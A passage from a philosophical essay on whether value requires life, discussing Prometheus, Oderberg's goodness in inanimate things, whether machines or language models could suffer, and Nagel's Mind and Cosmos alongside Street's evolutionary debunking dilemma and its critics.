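The novelist Ayn Rand argued for the same conclusion in "The Objectivist Ethics" (1961) by imagining a robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage, change or destroy. She claimed that the robot couldn't have values, because nothing could be a gain or a loss for it. She defined a value as something one acts to gain or keep, and she thought that acting for a value makes sense only if one faces some alternative. She thought the basic alternative is between existing and not existing, and that only living things face it.

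Rand seems right about this robot, but her description rules out much more than death. If nothing can change the robot, it can't feel pain, learn anything or be disappointed. To find out whether mortality matters, we should imagine something that can't die but can be affected.

Something can be bad for a creature that cannot die. In Greek myth, Zeus punished Prometheus by chaining him to a rock, where an eagle ate his liver every day and the liver grew back every night. Prometheus was immortal, so the eagle never threatened his existence, but its attacks were obviously bad for him. His immortality made things worse, because he couldn't hope to die.

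Jonas's followers could answer that nothing would feel pain if nothing had ever been in danger. That may well be true, but it is a claim about where pain came from. We can see that Prometheus's pain is bad for him without knowing whether his ancestors were mortal.

They could also point out that Prometheus is alive, since the gods of Greek myth eat, sleep and have children. They would be right, so the example doesn't refute the necessity claim, only the argument that things matter to living creatures because those creatures can die. If pain is bad for Prometheus because of how it feels, it would presumably be just as bad for something that felt it without being alive.

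### Goodness in salt and stars

A more radical view is that lifeless things are good even though they feel nothing. In *Being and goodness*, Oderberg (2014) defends the medieval doctrine that everything real is good. He says the primary sense of "good" applies whenever something fulfils an appetite, by which he means any natural tendency, even one that involves no wanting. In this sense, salt has an appetite for dissolving in water, and snowflakes have one for growing six branches.

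Oderberg first argues that goodness doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Suppose you see a mark in a tree's bark that forms a nearly perfect triangle. You could use it to teach a child about triangles, but he argues that it would be good for teaching because it is already a good triangle, not the reverse.

He then argues that every concrete object has a tendency to keep existing, and that fulfilling this tendency is good. A puddle evaporates when heat gives its molecules enough energy, and the same facts about molecular energy explain why it stays a puddle without heat. He thinks we can't explain why a thing stops existing without appealing to something that was keeping it in existence.

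Radioactive atoms seem to lack a tendency to last, because they decay without any outside cause. Half of any sample of tritium, a form of hydrogen, decays within 12.32 years. Oderberg replies that forces inside the nucleus hold it together until other forces overcome them, so even these atoms have the tendency.

He thinks that things can be good *for* living things only, so he doesn't claim that dissolving is good for the salt. But he argues that if we treat "good for" as basic, as Korsgaard does, we can't explain what is *good* about it. When a cat eats, it fulfils an appetite, and this is also good for the cat. If we set aside "for the cat", we are left with the fulfilment of an appetite, which we also find in salt. In his view, it would be an "intolerable mystery" if goodness itself had appeared only when life did.

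This last point is not very convincing. Nothing was poisonous until there were organisms to poison, though arsenic had existed for billions of years. That isn't mysterious, because being poisonous is a relation between a substance and an organism. Korsgaard thinks being good is also a relation, so she can say the same about goodness.

Fulfilling a tendency doesn't seem to be enough for what we ordinarily call value. When a salt crystal dissolves, it fulfils its tendency to dissolve and frustrates its tendency to go on existing, but the first doesn't seem to be a gain or the second a loss. Fitting a definition doesn't seem to be enough either. A well-drawn triangle is good in the sense that it closely fits the definition of a triangle, but a wound can be a good example of a stab wound in the same sense.

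In Oderberg's sense of "good", the claim that value requires life is false, because the first atoms were already good. But everything else that exists is also good in that sense, including a split rock and a dead bacterium. Someone who holds the claim could reply that they meant benefit and harm, which Oderberg grants may have begun with living things.

### Minds that are not alive

A lifeless mind that could suffer would be a better counterexample than mountains or salt. Many religions teach that the soul can suffer after the body has died. People who don't believe this can still understand it, and nobody denies that such suffering would be bad for the soul on the grounds that souls don't metabolise. Someone who claims that value requires life could reply that souls are alive in some wider sense. But if "alive" just means having a mind, the claim is no longer about the kind of life that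 bacteria have, and it comes close to what Sidgwick said about consciousness.

Machines raise the same problem in a form that scientists might be able to investigate. If the self-repairing robot discussed earlier had a good of its own, it would be because of how it functions. A machine that felt pain would have a good of its own regardless of how it functioned. If such a machine is possible and isn't alive, then value isn't limited to living things.

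In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and he defended this view again in a 2026 essay. We can run the same program on different computers, but Seth doubts that we can separate what a brain does from what it is made of in the same way. He thinks the brain's basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating things like heartbeat and blood chemistry. In his view, emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside, and the regulation extends down to the metabolism of individual cells. He doesn't claim to have proved that a computer can't be conscious, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like living things.

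Heylighen likewise thinks that language models can't suffer, because they produce things for others and don't have to maintain themselves. He may be right that they don't suffer, but the myth of Prometheus gives us a reason to doubt his explanation. If an immortal like Prometheus can suffer, then having one's existence in danger isn't part of what suffering is. To defend his explanation, Heylighen would have to show that only fragile things can in fact come to have feelings.

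In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) draw on recent work by Alexander Lerchner to make a different argument. They say that a computation is a description someone applies to a physical process, whereas consciousness is a feature of the process itself. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and they think a computer model of a mind isn't conscious either. Putting the computer in a robot makes no difference, in their view, because the program still works only on numbers. The robot's sensors turn light and heat into voltages and then into numbers, and its motors turn the program's results into movement.

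Critics can point out that the brain doesn't deal directly with light either, since the eye turns light into electrical signals. Bishop and Nasuto would reply that those signals are physical, while numbers are only our way of describing a chip. But the chip's voltages are physical too, and some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski, hold that computation is a real property of certain physical mechanisms. Bishop and Nasuto answer that someone still has to decide which states of the mechanism to count and where its boundaries are. Even if they are right, describing the chip differently doesn't change what it does, and we can still ask whether any of it is felt.

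Another objection is that simulating something sometimes produces the real thing. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator does add. So we need to know whether consciousness is more like a storm or more like addition. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that it is more like addition. He imagined replacing someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the cells did. The person would still behave normally and say "That hurts" when pricked. It is hard to believe that their pain would gradually fade without their noticing, or that one particular chip would end it.

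Seth replies that perfect replacements may be impossible. There is some evidence that nerve cells fire partly to deal with the by-products of their own metabolism, and a chip that copied this exactly would need a metabolism too. Chalmers's supporters can say that the chips need to copy only what matters for experience. But nobody yet knows what that is, so the argument doesn't settle whether it includes metabolism.

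People who doubt that computers could be conscious often don't claim that only living things can be. Bishop and Nasuto think that consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism, but they don't rule out artificial consciousness. They also quote Lerchner as saying that a non-biological system could in principle meet the necessary physical conditions.

If Seth is right that only living things can feel, then the necessity claim is true of pleasure and pain, but we learn this by studying consciousness, not by analysing the idea of value. Someone who says that a lifeless machine is in agony, and that this is bad for it, isn't misusing the word "bad", even if no such machine could exist. But someone who accepted that the machine was in agony and denied that this could be bad for it, because it has no metabolism, would seem not to understand what agony is. The biological view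 also doesn't establish the necessity claim for every kind of value, since it has no bearing on whether unseen mountains are good.

A machine that suffered would, like a knife, have come after life, so it would be compatible with Nagel's date for the beginning of value. A mind that existed before any organisms would be a greater problem. Many theists believe that God was good, and perhaps happy, before creating anything. They usually call God living, but don't mean that God feeds or grows. If they are right, value is older than the kind of life with which Nagel's history begins.

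## Whether value explains why there is life

In *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel suggests that life may exist partly because nothing could be good or bad without it. Value might then come before life even if, as Nagel believes, there is no God. This suggestion is the most radical idea in the book, and most reviewers rejected it.

He approaches it through a puzzle about knowledge. If evolution shaped what we value, why should our values match truths that don't depend on us? Sharon Street, his colleague at New York University, had argued in 2006 that realists have no good answer.

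### Street's dilemma

Street starts with judgements that nearly everyone makes. We think we have a reason to stay alive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay kindness. Creatures who thought the opposite would soon die out, because they would walk off cliffs, neglect their young and attack their friends. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them, which suggests that some of these tendencies are older than language.

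She thinks selection acted on tendencies simpler than moral beliefs, such as the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks. People don't inherit moral beliefs on her account, but these tendencies influenced what our ancestors believed once they could reason. She admits that this is partly speculation, and says her argument holds only if this account is roughly right.

Realists then have to say how natural selection is related to independent truths about value. Street compares denying any relation to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might get there, but only by luck. If selection pushed us towards whatever left the most descendants, and this had nothing to do with what is really valuable, then most of our value judgements are probably wrong.

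Realists about value could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what is valuable. Derek Parfit thought evolution might have given us an ability to respond to reasons, as it gave cheetahs their speed. Street calls this the tracking account and argues that it is poor science because there is a simpler explanation. People who believed they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for their children. The belief linked a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex does when you touch something hot, and it would have done this whether or not it was true.

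The simpler explanation also accounts for beliefs we now think are mistaken. People tend to treat members of their own group better than outsiders. Selection could have produced this tendency even if it isn't justified, but if we evolved to see the truth about value, it is surprising that we get this so wrong. A defender of tracking could reply that good eyes also fall for illusions. But we know how light from an object reaches the eye, so we can explain why sight usually works and why it sometimes fails. Nobody has a similar account of how independent values affect us.

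Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to tracking are flawed, and that realists can therefore escape the dilemma. Nagel can't use this defence, because he agrees with Street that independent values play no part in the Darwinian explanation.

### Two replies that Nagel passes over

Lott points out that Nagel doesn't discuss the two most prominent replies to Street. One is that we can correct our inherited attitudes by reasoning about them. Street accepts that reasoning has greatly changed what people value. But she thinks it can't help if nearly all our value judgements were wrong to begin with, because we can test them only against other value judgements.

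For example, someone might stop favouring their own group after noticing that outsiders suffer just as much. This corrects one inherited attitude by relying on another, that suffering matters. If suffering does matter, we can reason from that to correct many of our other attitudes. So this reply can work, but only if we have reason to trust at least one of our starting points.

The philosopher David Enoch tried to provide such a reason in 2010. His argument, as Lott reports it, goes roughly like this:

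1. Believing that survival is good helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and would have helped them even if it were false.
2. Survival is in fact good.
3. So evolution gave us a true belief, although it didn't give us the belief *because* it was true.

Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony. A falling barometer and a coming storm go together in a similar way, because low air pressure explains both. The barometer doesn't cause or detect the storm. In Enoch's argument, the third factor, like the air pressure, is that survival is good. If so, evolution has been pushing us towards something good. The match extends to other beliefs, because if survival is good, then food, safety and looking after children are usually good too.

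The obvious objection is that the second step assumes one of the judgements whose reliability is in question. Enoch could answer that we can't avoid this kind of circularity. Biologists relied partly on their own eyesight to learn how eyes evolved, and we don't think that makes their conclusions worthless.

That is a fair answer, but Street's reasoning lions could argue the same way. They could assume that killing a rival's cubs is good, observe that believing this had helped their ancestors to breed, and conclude that evolution had given them a true belief. Enoch's argument shows that if we are right about the value of survival, this isn't an extraordinary coincidence, but the argument doesn't help us find out whether we are right.

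Survival also isn't always good for the one who survives, as when someone lives for years in agony. Enoch needs only a rough match, but pain might be a better starting point than survival. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma whether a certain value claim is true or false, so the dilemma gives them nothing new to worry about.

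Street had already argued that pain doesn't help the realist. Suppose a patient with a broken leg takes a drug and starts to enjoy the sensation in the leg. If the sensation still counts as pain, it is hard to believe that the patient has any reason to stop it for its own sake, though there are other reasons to let the leg heal. If it no longer counts as pain, then minding a sensation is part of what makes it pain, and pain is bad partly because of the sufferer's own attitude.

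Nagel already grants this about pain someone is feeling now. The example he finds most convincing therefore gives him no advantage over his opponents, and Street can say that evolution explains why we care about future pain and other people's pain.

### Value that begins with valuing

Street's own solution is to give up the idea that truths about value are independent of us. She illustrates this with constructivism, the view that you have a reason to do something if you would still think so after making all your value judgements fit together. On this view, people can still be mistaken. Someone might think it is fine to treat outsiders badly, but discover on reflection that this conflicts with things they value more.

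On this view, it is no coincidence that evolution led us to hate breaking our bones and that breaking them is bad. It is bad because our hatred of it survives reflection. What we value explains what is valuable, so we don't need an ability to detect value that is independent of our attitudes.

Street writes that nothing was valuable before life began, and that life then "began to value". Her history resembles Nagel's, but she has to leave out bacteria, because even the simplest valuing, as she describes it, might involve a conscious push or pull, which bacteria probably don't feel. She compares valuing with the mechanism that makes a Venus flytrap close on an insect, because both link a situation to a useful response. But she doesn't say that the flytrap values anything, so an organism can apparently live its whole life without making anything valuable.

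Street can keep the rest of Nagel's order. Animals that mind their pain come first, followed by creatures that can ask whether they should act on what they feel. Some of these creatures then come to care about reasons that don't depend on their own good. She even says that value eventually "grew to be able to stand partly on its own", since people can now notice that something matters and come to care about it as a result.

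Nagel and a constructivist would differ mainly in how they describe the last step. Nagel would say people discovered that a stranger's pain gives them a reason to act. A constructivist would say it gives them a reason only if that judgement fits with the rest of what they value. Most people would probably pass this test, but a consistently selfish person might not, and the constructivist would then have to say that this person had no such reason.

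### What Nagel thinks needs explaining

Nagel reverses Street's argument. He is more confident that pain is really bad than that the Darwinian account is complete, so he concludes that the account is missing something. He admits it is strange to use a philosophical claim against a scientific theory supported by evidence. Still, he thinks our ability to reason about value is one of the facts a theory of our origins has to explain.

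In *Do You Only Have a Brain?* (The Nation, 2012), the philosophers Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg reply that biologists needn't worry, because Street's conclusion is at least as plausible as Nagel's. They also doubt that Nagel has common sense on his side, since many people think morality varies from one society to another. These are good points against expecting biologists to change their theories because of this argument alone.

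Lott thinks Street is mostly a distraction from Nagel's real concern. Her argument is about whether we could know independent truths about value. Nagel also wants to know why there should be any value, and any creatures able to recognise it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The world is intelligible, so its most important features have explanations and aren't just brute facts.
2. The existence of value is one of these features, and so is our ability to recognise it.
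3. An explanation of them has to show why value was likely to appear, not just trace the causes of the organisms that have it.
4. Value comes with life, so a full explanation of life must also explain value.
5. Nagel doubts that physics, chemistry and natural selection can fully explain how organisms arose. Even if they could, they would make it an accident that anything in those organisms' lives has value.
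6. So perhaps nature has a tendency to produce beings that can have a good.

Nagel supports the third step with the example of a pocket calculator. If you press "3", "+", "5" and "=", the figure "8" appears. The movement of electrons through the circuits explains why that shape lights up, but not why the calculator gave the right answer. To explain that, we have to mention the rules of arithmetic and the designer who built the machine to follow them.

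The calculator shows how an explanation can leave something out, but it suggests a different conclusion from Nagel's. The calculator gives the right answer because somebody intended it to. If life were like the calculator in this respect, the natural explanation would be a designer. Nagel prefers to avoid a designer, so he needs another kind of explanation that accounts for the same facts.

### How natural teleology would work

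Teleology is explanation by ends or purposes. Nagel proposes a natural teleology in which nature tends towards certain outcomes, although nobody intends them. For this to work, the ordinary laws of physics must leave some things to chance. Further laws would then make some changes more likely because of what those changes could lead to.

Suppose that, according to physics, two equally stable molecules each have a one-in-a-million chance of forming in a pool. One of them could be a step towards a molecule that copies itself. A teleological law might raise the precursor's chance to ten in a million. It would then be more likely to form only because it lay on the way to life, not because of anything about it at the time.

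Nagel describes such laws as "biased toward the marvelous", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Roger White. White used it to object that a designer might want living creatures, but if nobody is choosing, there is no reason to expect a bias in nature to favour life over anything else. Nagel answers that the bias could be towards value. He therefore needs value to explain why nature would tend towards organisms rather than, say, unusually large rocks.

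Nagel accepts that natural selection largely explains which forms of life survived, but he thinks something else may explain the genetic material and the range of possible forms from which it selected. Sober (2012) observes in *Remarkable Facts* that this makes evolutionary theory incomplete rather than false, even though Nagel sometimes says that the theory conflicts with realism.

Nagel offers his teleological ideas as possibilities, "without positive conviction". He isn't even confident that purposes without intentions make sense. He is convinced only that if realism is true, our ability to judge value can't be just a product of chance and natural selection.

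Reitsma explains this mixture of boldness and caution by comparing the book with Nagel's 1971 essay "The Absurd". There Nagel held that we can't give up our basic commitments or prove that they are sound, so we should keep them with some irony. The comparison helps explain Nagel's tone, but it doesn't make his proposal more likely to be true.

### Evil, bacteria and the purpose of life

Nagel acknowledges that when value appeared, evil appeared too. Living things suffer and fail as well as thrive, so he can't say that nature tends towards the good. He suggests instead that it tends to produce more complex forms and more variety among them.

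A tendency towards complex forms would produce the same plants and animals even if nothing in their lives were good or bad. Value would then play no part in the explanation, which is the fault Nagel found in the Darwinian account. If he says instead that nature tends towards complexity because complex beings can have a good, then value does play a part. But a planet where every creature was miserable would satisfy this tendency as well as a happy one would. We can understand why someone might make a thing because it is good, but it is much harder to understand why anything should happen because it will be either good or bad.

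Nagel's proposal also fits poorly with his first stage. He says that life may exist because it is needed for value "and ultimately" for the recognition of value, which makes early bacteria look like steps towards us. But he also says that a bacterium has its own good because of its proper functioning, which doesn't depend on whether its descendants will ever think.

Progress towards conscious life can easily conflict with what is good for particular organisms. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that gave off oxygen began to change the Earth's atmosphere. The oxygen was poisonous to many other microbes, though animals later came to depend on it. If nature was tending towards conscious life, those microbes died as part of its progress, but that made their deaths no better for them.

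Nagel could say that bacteria are ends as well as means, since they already have a good, which would avoid suggesting that they exist only for our sake. But if bacteria are enough to fulfil nature's tendency towards value, that tendency doesn't explain why anything more than bacteria evolved. To explain animals and people, he has to say that nature also tends towards conscious and reflective life. He can say this as long as he doesn't use that larger tendency to decide what is good for a bacterium.

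Nagel's proposal also depends on the claim that value requires life. If a lifeless mind could be happy or miserable, value could have arisen without organisms. Nagel would then need to explain why it arose through life, the slower route.

### Could a realist leave the history to Darwin?

Lott argues that someone can reject reductionism and be a realist about value without accepting any of this. He separates the question of what we need in order to understand living things and people from the question of how they came to exist.

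A vet who says that a dog's heart is failing has to know what hearts do for dogs, which she can't learn from physics alone. But she doesn't have to believe that evolution was aiming at hearts. Similarly, to understand why a woman gave her friend an aspirin, we may have to mention that pain is bad. It doesn't follow that we have to mention this to explain how human beings evolved. Lott finds views of this kind in Michael Thompson's account of organisms and Talbot Brewer's account of action, both of which are compatible with a Darwinian history.

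Nagel calls positions like this quietism. He thinks that if there is one world, we should want one account of both its history and its value. He considers refusing to look for such an account as radical as anything he proposes. *Nagel on Mind and Consciousness* traces his concern to a tension between understanding ourselves as conscious, rational beings who respond to value and understanding ourselves as parts of a natural order that exists independently of us.

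Lott replies that we can look at ourselves from outside in several ways, even if no single account includes all the others. This seems right, since an economist and a chemist can both explain something about a banknote, and we don't think the chemist's explanation fails because it doesn't mention money. Lott shares some of Nagel's dissatisfaction with the idea that everything we care about is a lucky accident. But he suggests, with Albert Camus in mind, that we may want an explanation the world can't give us.

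The philosopher John Dupré, who reviewed the book, also rejects reductionism without following Nagel in concluding that evolution needs purposes. He had argued for decades that the sciences don't reduce to physics.

### Remarkable things that were not likely

Several reviewers objected to Nagel's standard for a good explanation. In *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel assumes that some things are so remarkable that we must explain them as non-accidental to understand the world. Sober thinks Beethoven's existence was both remarkable and a fluke. Improbable events can also have good explanations. If a couple has two daughters, genetics explains how each came to be a girl, although the chance of two girls was only about one in four.

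Sober also shows that a process can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is likely. Suppose consciousness required 199 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of happening if the previous one had happened. The chance of completing them all would be 0.99 to the power of 199, or about 14 per cent. We might understand every step and still find that consciousness was improbable from the start.

It also matters which event we are trying to explain. Evelyn Marie Adams won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months in the 1980s. It was very unlikely that she in particular would do this, but much more likely that someone would eventually win some lottery twice. Similarly, consciousness may have been improbable on Earth but quite likely to appear somewhere in such a large universe.

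Leiter and Weisberg agree that we can often explain an event we couldn't have predicted. They add that Nagel says too little about what natural teleology is. He mentions principles by which matter organises itself, but chemists and biologists already study how simple processes produce complex order, and he doesn't explain why their work isn't enough.

These are strong objections to the demand that life must have been likely. They are less effective against the worry that Street and Nagel share about our beliefs. A couple's two daughters don't have to match anything, but if a student who had never studied got every answer right on a long exam, we wouldn't be satisfied to hear that unlikely things sometimes happen. If our values match independent truths, that seems to need an explanation. Enoch's reply is more useful to a realist here than Sober's lottery.

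In a separate reply about ethics, Sober says that moral truths are supposed to guide what we do, not to explain why we believe in them, so we shouldn't deny that they exist just because biologists don't need them. That is a good answer to the charge that moral truths are unnecessary, but it doesn't explain how we came to know them.

Sober is most convincing about teleology itself. He accepts that flowers are bright because this attracts pollinators, since natural selection explains how that came to be true. Nagel needs purposes that have no such causal explanation, and Sober complains that Nagel never gives even one modest example. A later event also doesn't explain an earlier one just by making it more probable. If you hear that someone went on a spending spree on Wednesday, you may think it more likely that they won the lottery on Tuesday, but the spending doesn't explain the win.

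### The biological evidence

In *Awaiting a New Darwin*, the biologist Orr (2013) criticises Nagel's doubts about evolution more directly. Nagel finds it hard to believe that chemistry alone could have produced the first self-copying cell, or that the right mutations kept occurring afterwards. Orr replies that the origin of the first cell, though unsolved, looks less hopeless a problem than it once did. Modern cells need proteins to copy DNA and DNA to make those proteins, so it was hard to see how either could have come first. In the 1980s, biologists discovered that RNA can both carry hereditary information and speed up chemical reactions. Early life may therefore have managed with RNA alone.

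The mutations a species needs usually don't turn up. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and Orr gives *Tyrannosaurus rex* as an example. It is easy for us to imagine that the right mutations always turn up, because we belong to a line that happened to survive.

Charles Darwin had a similar disagreement with the American botanist Asa Gray, who thought something might lead variation in useful directions. Darwin replied that breeders had produced the fantail pigeon by selecting birds with unusual tails, and that he couldn't believe those tails had varied to please a few fanciers. His example shows that variation can look directed when someone or something is merely selecting from it, though it doesn't disprove a slight tendency over billions of years.

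*An Author Attracts Unlikely Allies* (Schuessler 2013) reports the further objection that many lineages have become simpler over time. Nagel can reply that he proposed a tendency towards variety, not a rule that every lineage must become more complex. But the more exceptions he allows, the harder it is to say what evidence would count against the tendency. Biologists can't test it until someone works out how much more likely it makes any particular event.

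### What Nagel and his sympathisers have answered

According to Schuessler, Nagel had not publicly replied to his critics by February 2013. That August he published a short summary of the book's main argument in The New York Times, but did not answer the reviews individually.

Some of Nagel's defenders complain that reviewers judged a work of philosophy as if it were science. This is partly fair, because much of the book is about what would count as a satisfactory explanation. But Nagel also suggests that some physical events are more likely than physics implies, and scientists are entitled to ask for evidence of that. The complaint also doesn't apply to every critic, since Sober, Leiter, Weisberg and Dupré are philosophers. *Nagel and his critics, Part III* (2012), a sympathetic blog post, praises Sober for recognising that Nagel, having argued against reductionism elsewhere, was mainly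 exploring what follows if it is false.

A better defence is that present science may change. According to *Tilting Against Naïve Materialism* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Nagel holds that future physics might differ from ours as much as ours differs from Aristotle's. Orr also grants this point. It is a reason not to rule out natural teleology, but physics could change in many ways, and that possibility doesn't favour the change Nagel proposes.

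Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, called his review in the London Review of Books "Not Sufficiently Reassuring". Many people would find it reassuring to learn that the universe had been tending towards beings like us, or at least towards beings whose lives could go well. But our dissatisfaction with the alternative isn't much evidence about whether it was.

### If life was an accident

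If there is no such tendency, and the first cell formed through a very unlikely series of chemical events, Nagel would lose his explanation of why there is life, but his account of what happened afterwards would be unaffected. If a bacterium has a good because it can function well or badly, it has that good however it came to exist. Similarly, the fact that rabbits might never have evolved doesn't make a rabbit's pain any less bad.

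We already distinguish why a person exists from why things can go well or badly for them. An unplanned child can still be happy or miserable, and has the same reasons to avoid pain as any other child.

The later stages don't depend on teleology either. The ability to recognise reasons could have arisen by accident, or as a by-product of other abilities that helped creatures survive. Sober points out that Darwin explained our talent for abstract reasoning as a by-product of this kind. Street objects that an ability to detect independent values would be too specialised to arise by luck, just as an eye would be too specialised to appear as a side effect of something else. A realist can answer that general reasoning may be enough without a special ability, once a creature knows from its own experience that pain is bad and can understand that others feel it too.

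That answer still assumes that we learn something from our own pain about value that doesn't depend on our attitudes. If Street is right, we learn no such thing, and the last two stages describe how our values developed, not what we discovered. Natural teleology wouldn't settle this dispute, because even if nature tended to produce creatures with firm beliefs about good and bad, we would still have to ask whether those beliefs were true.
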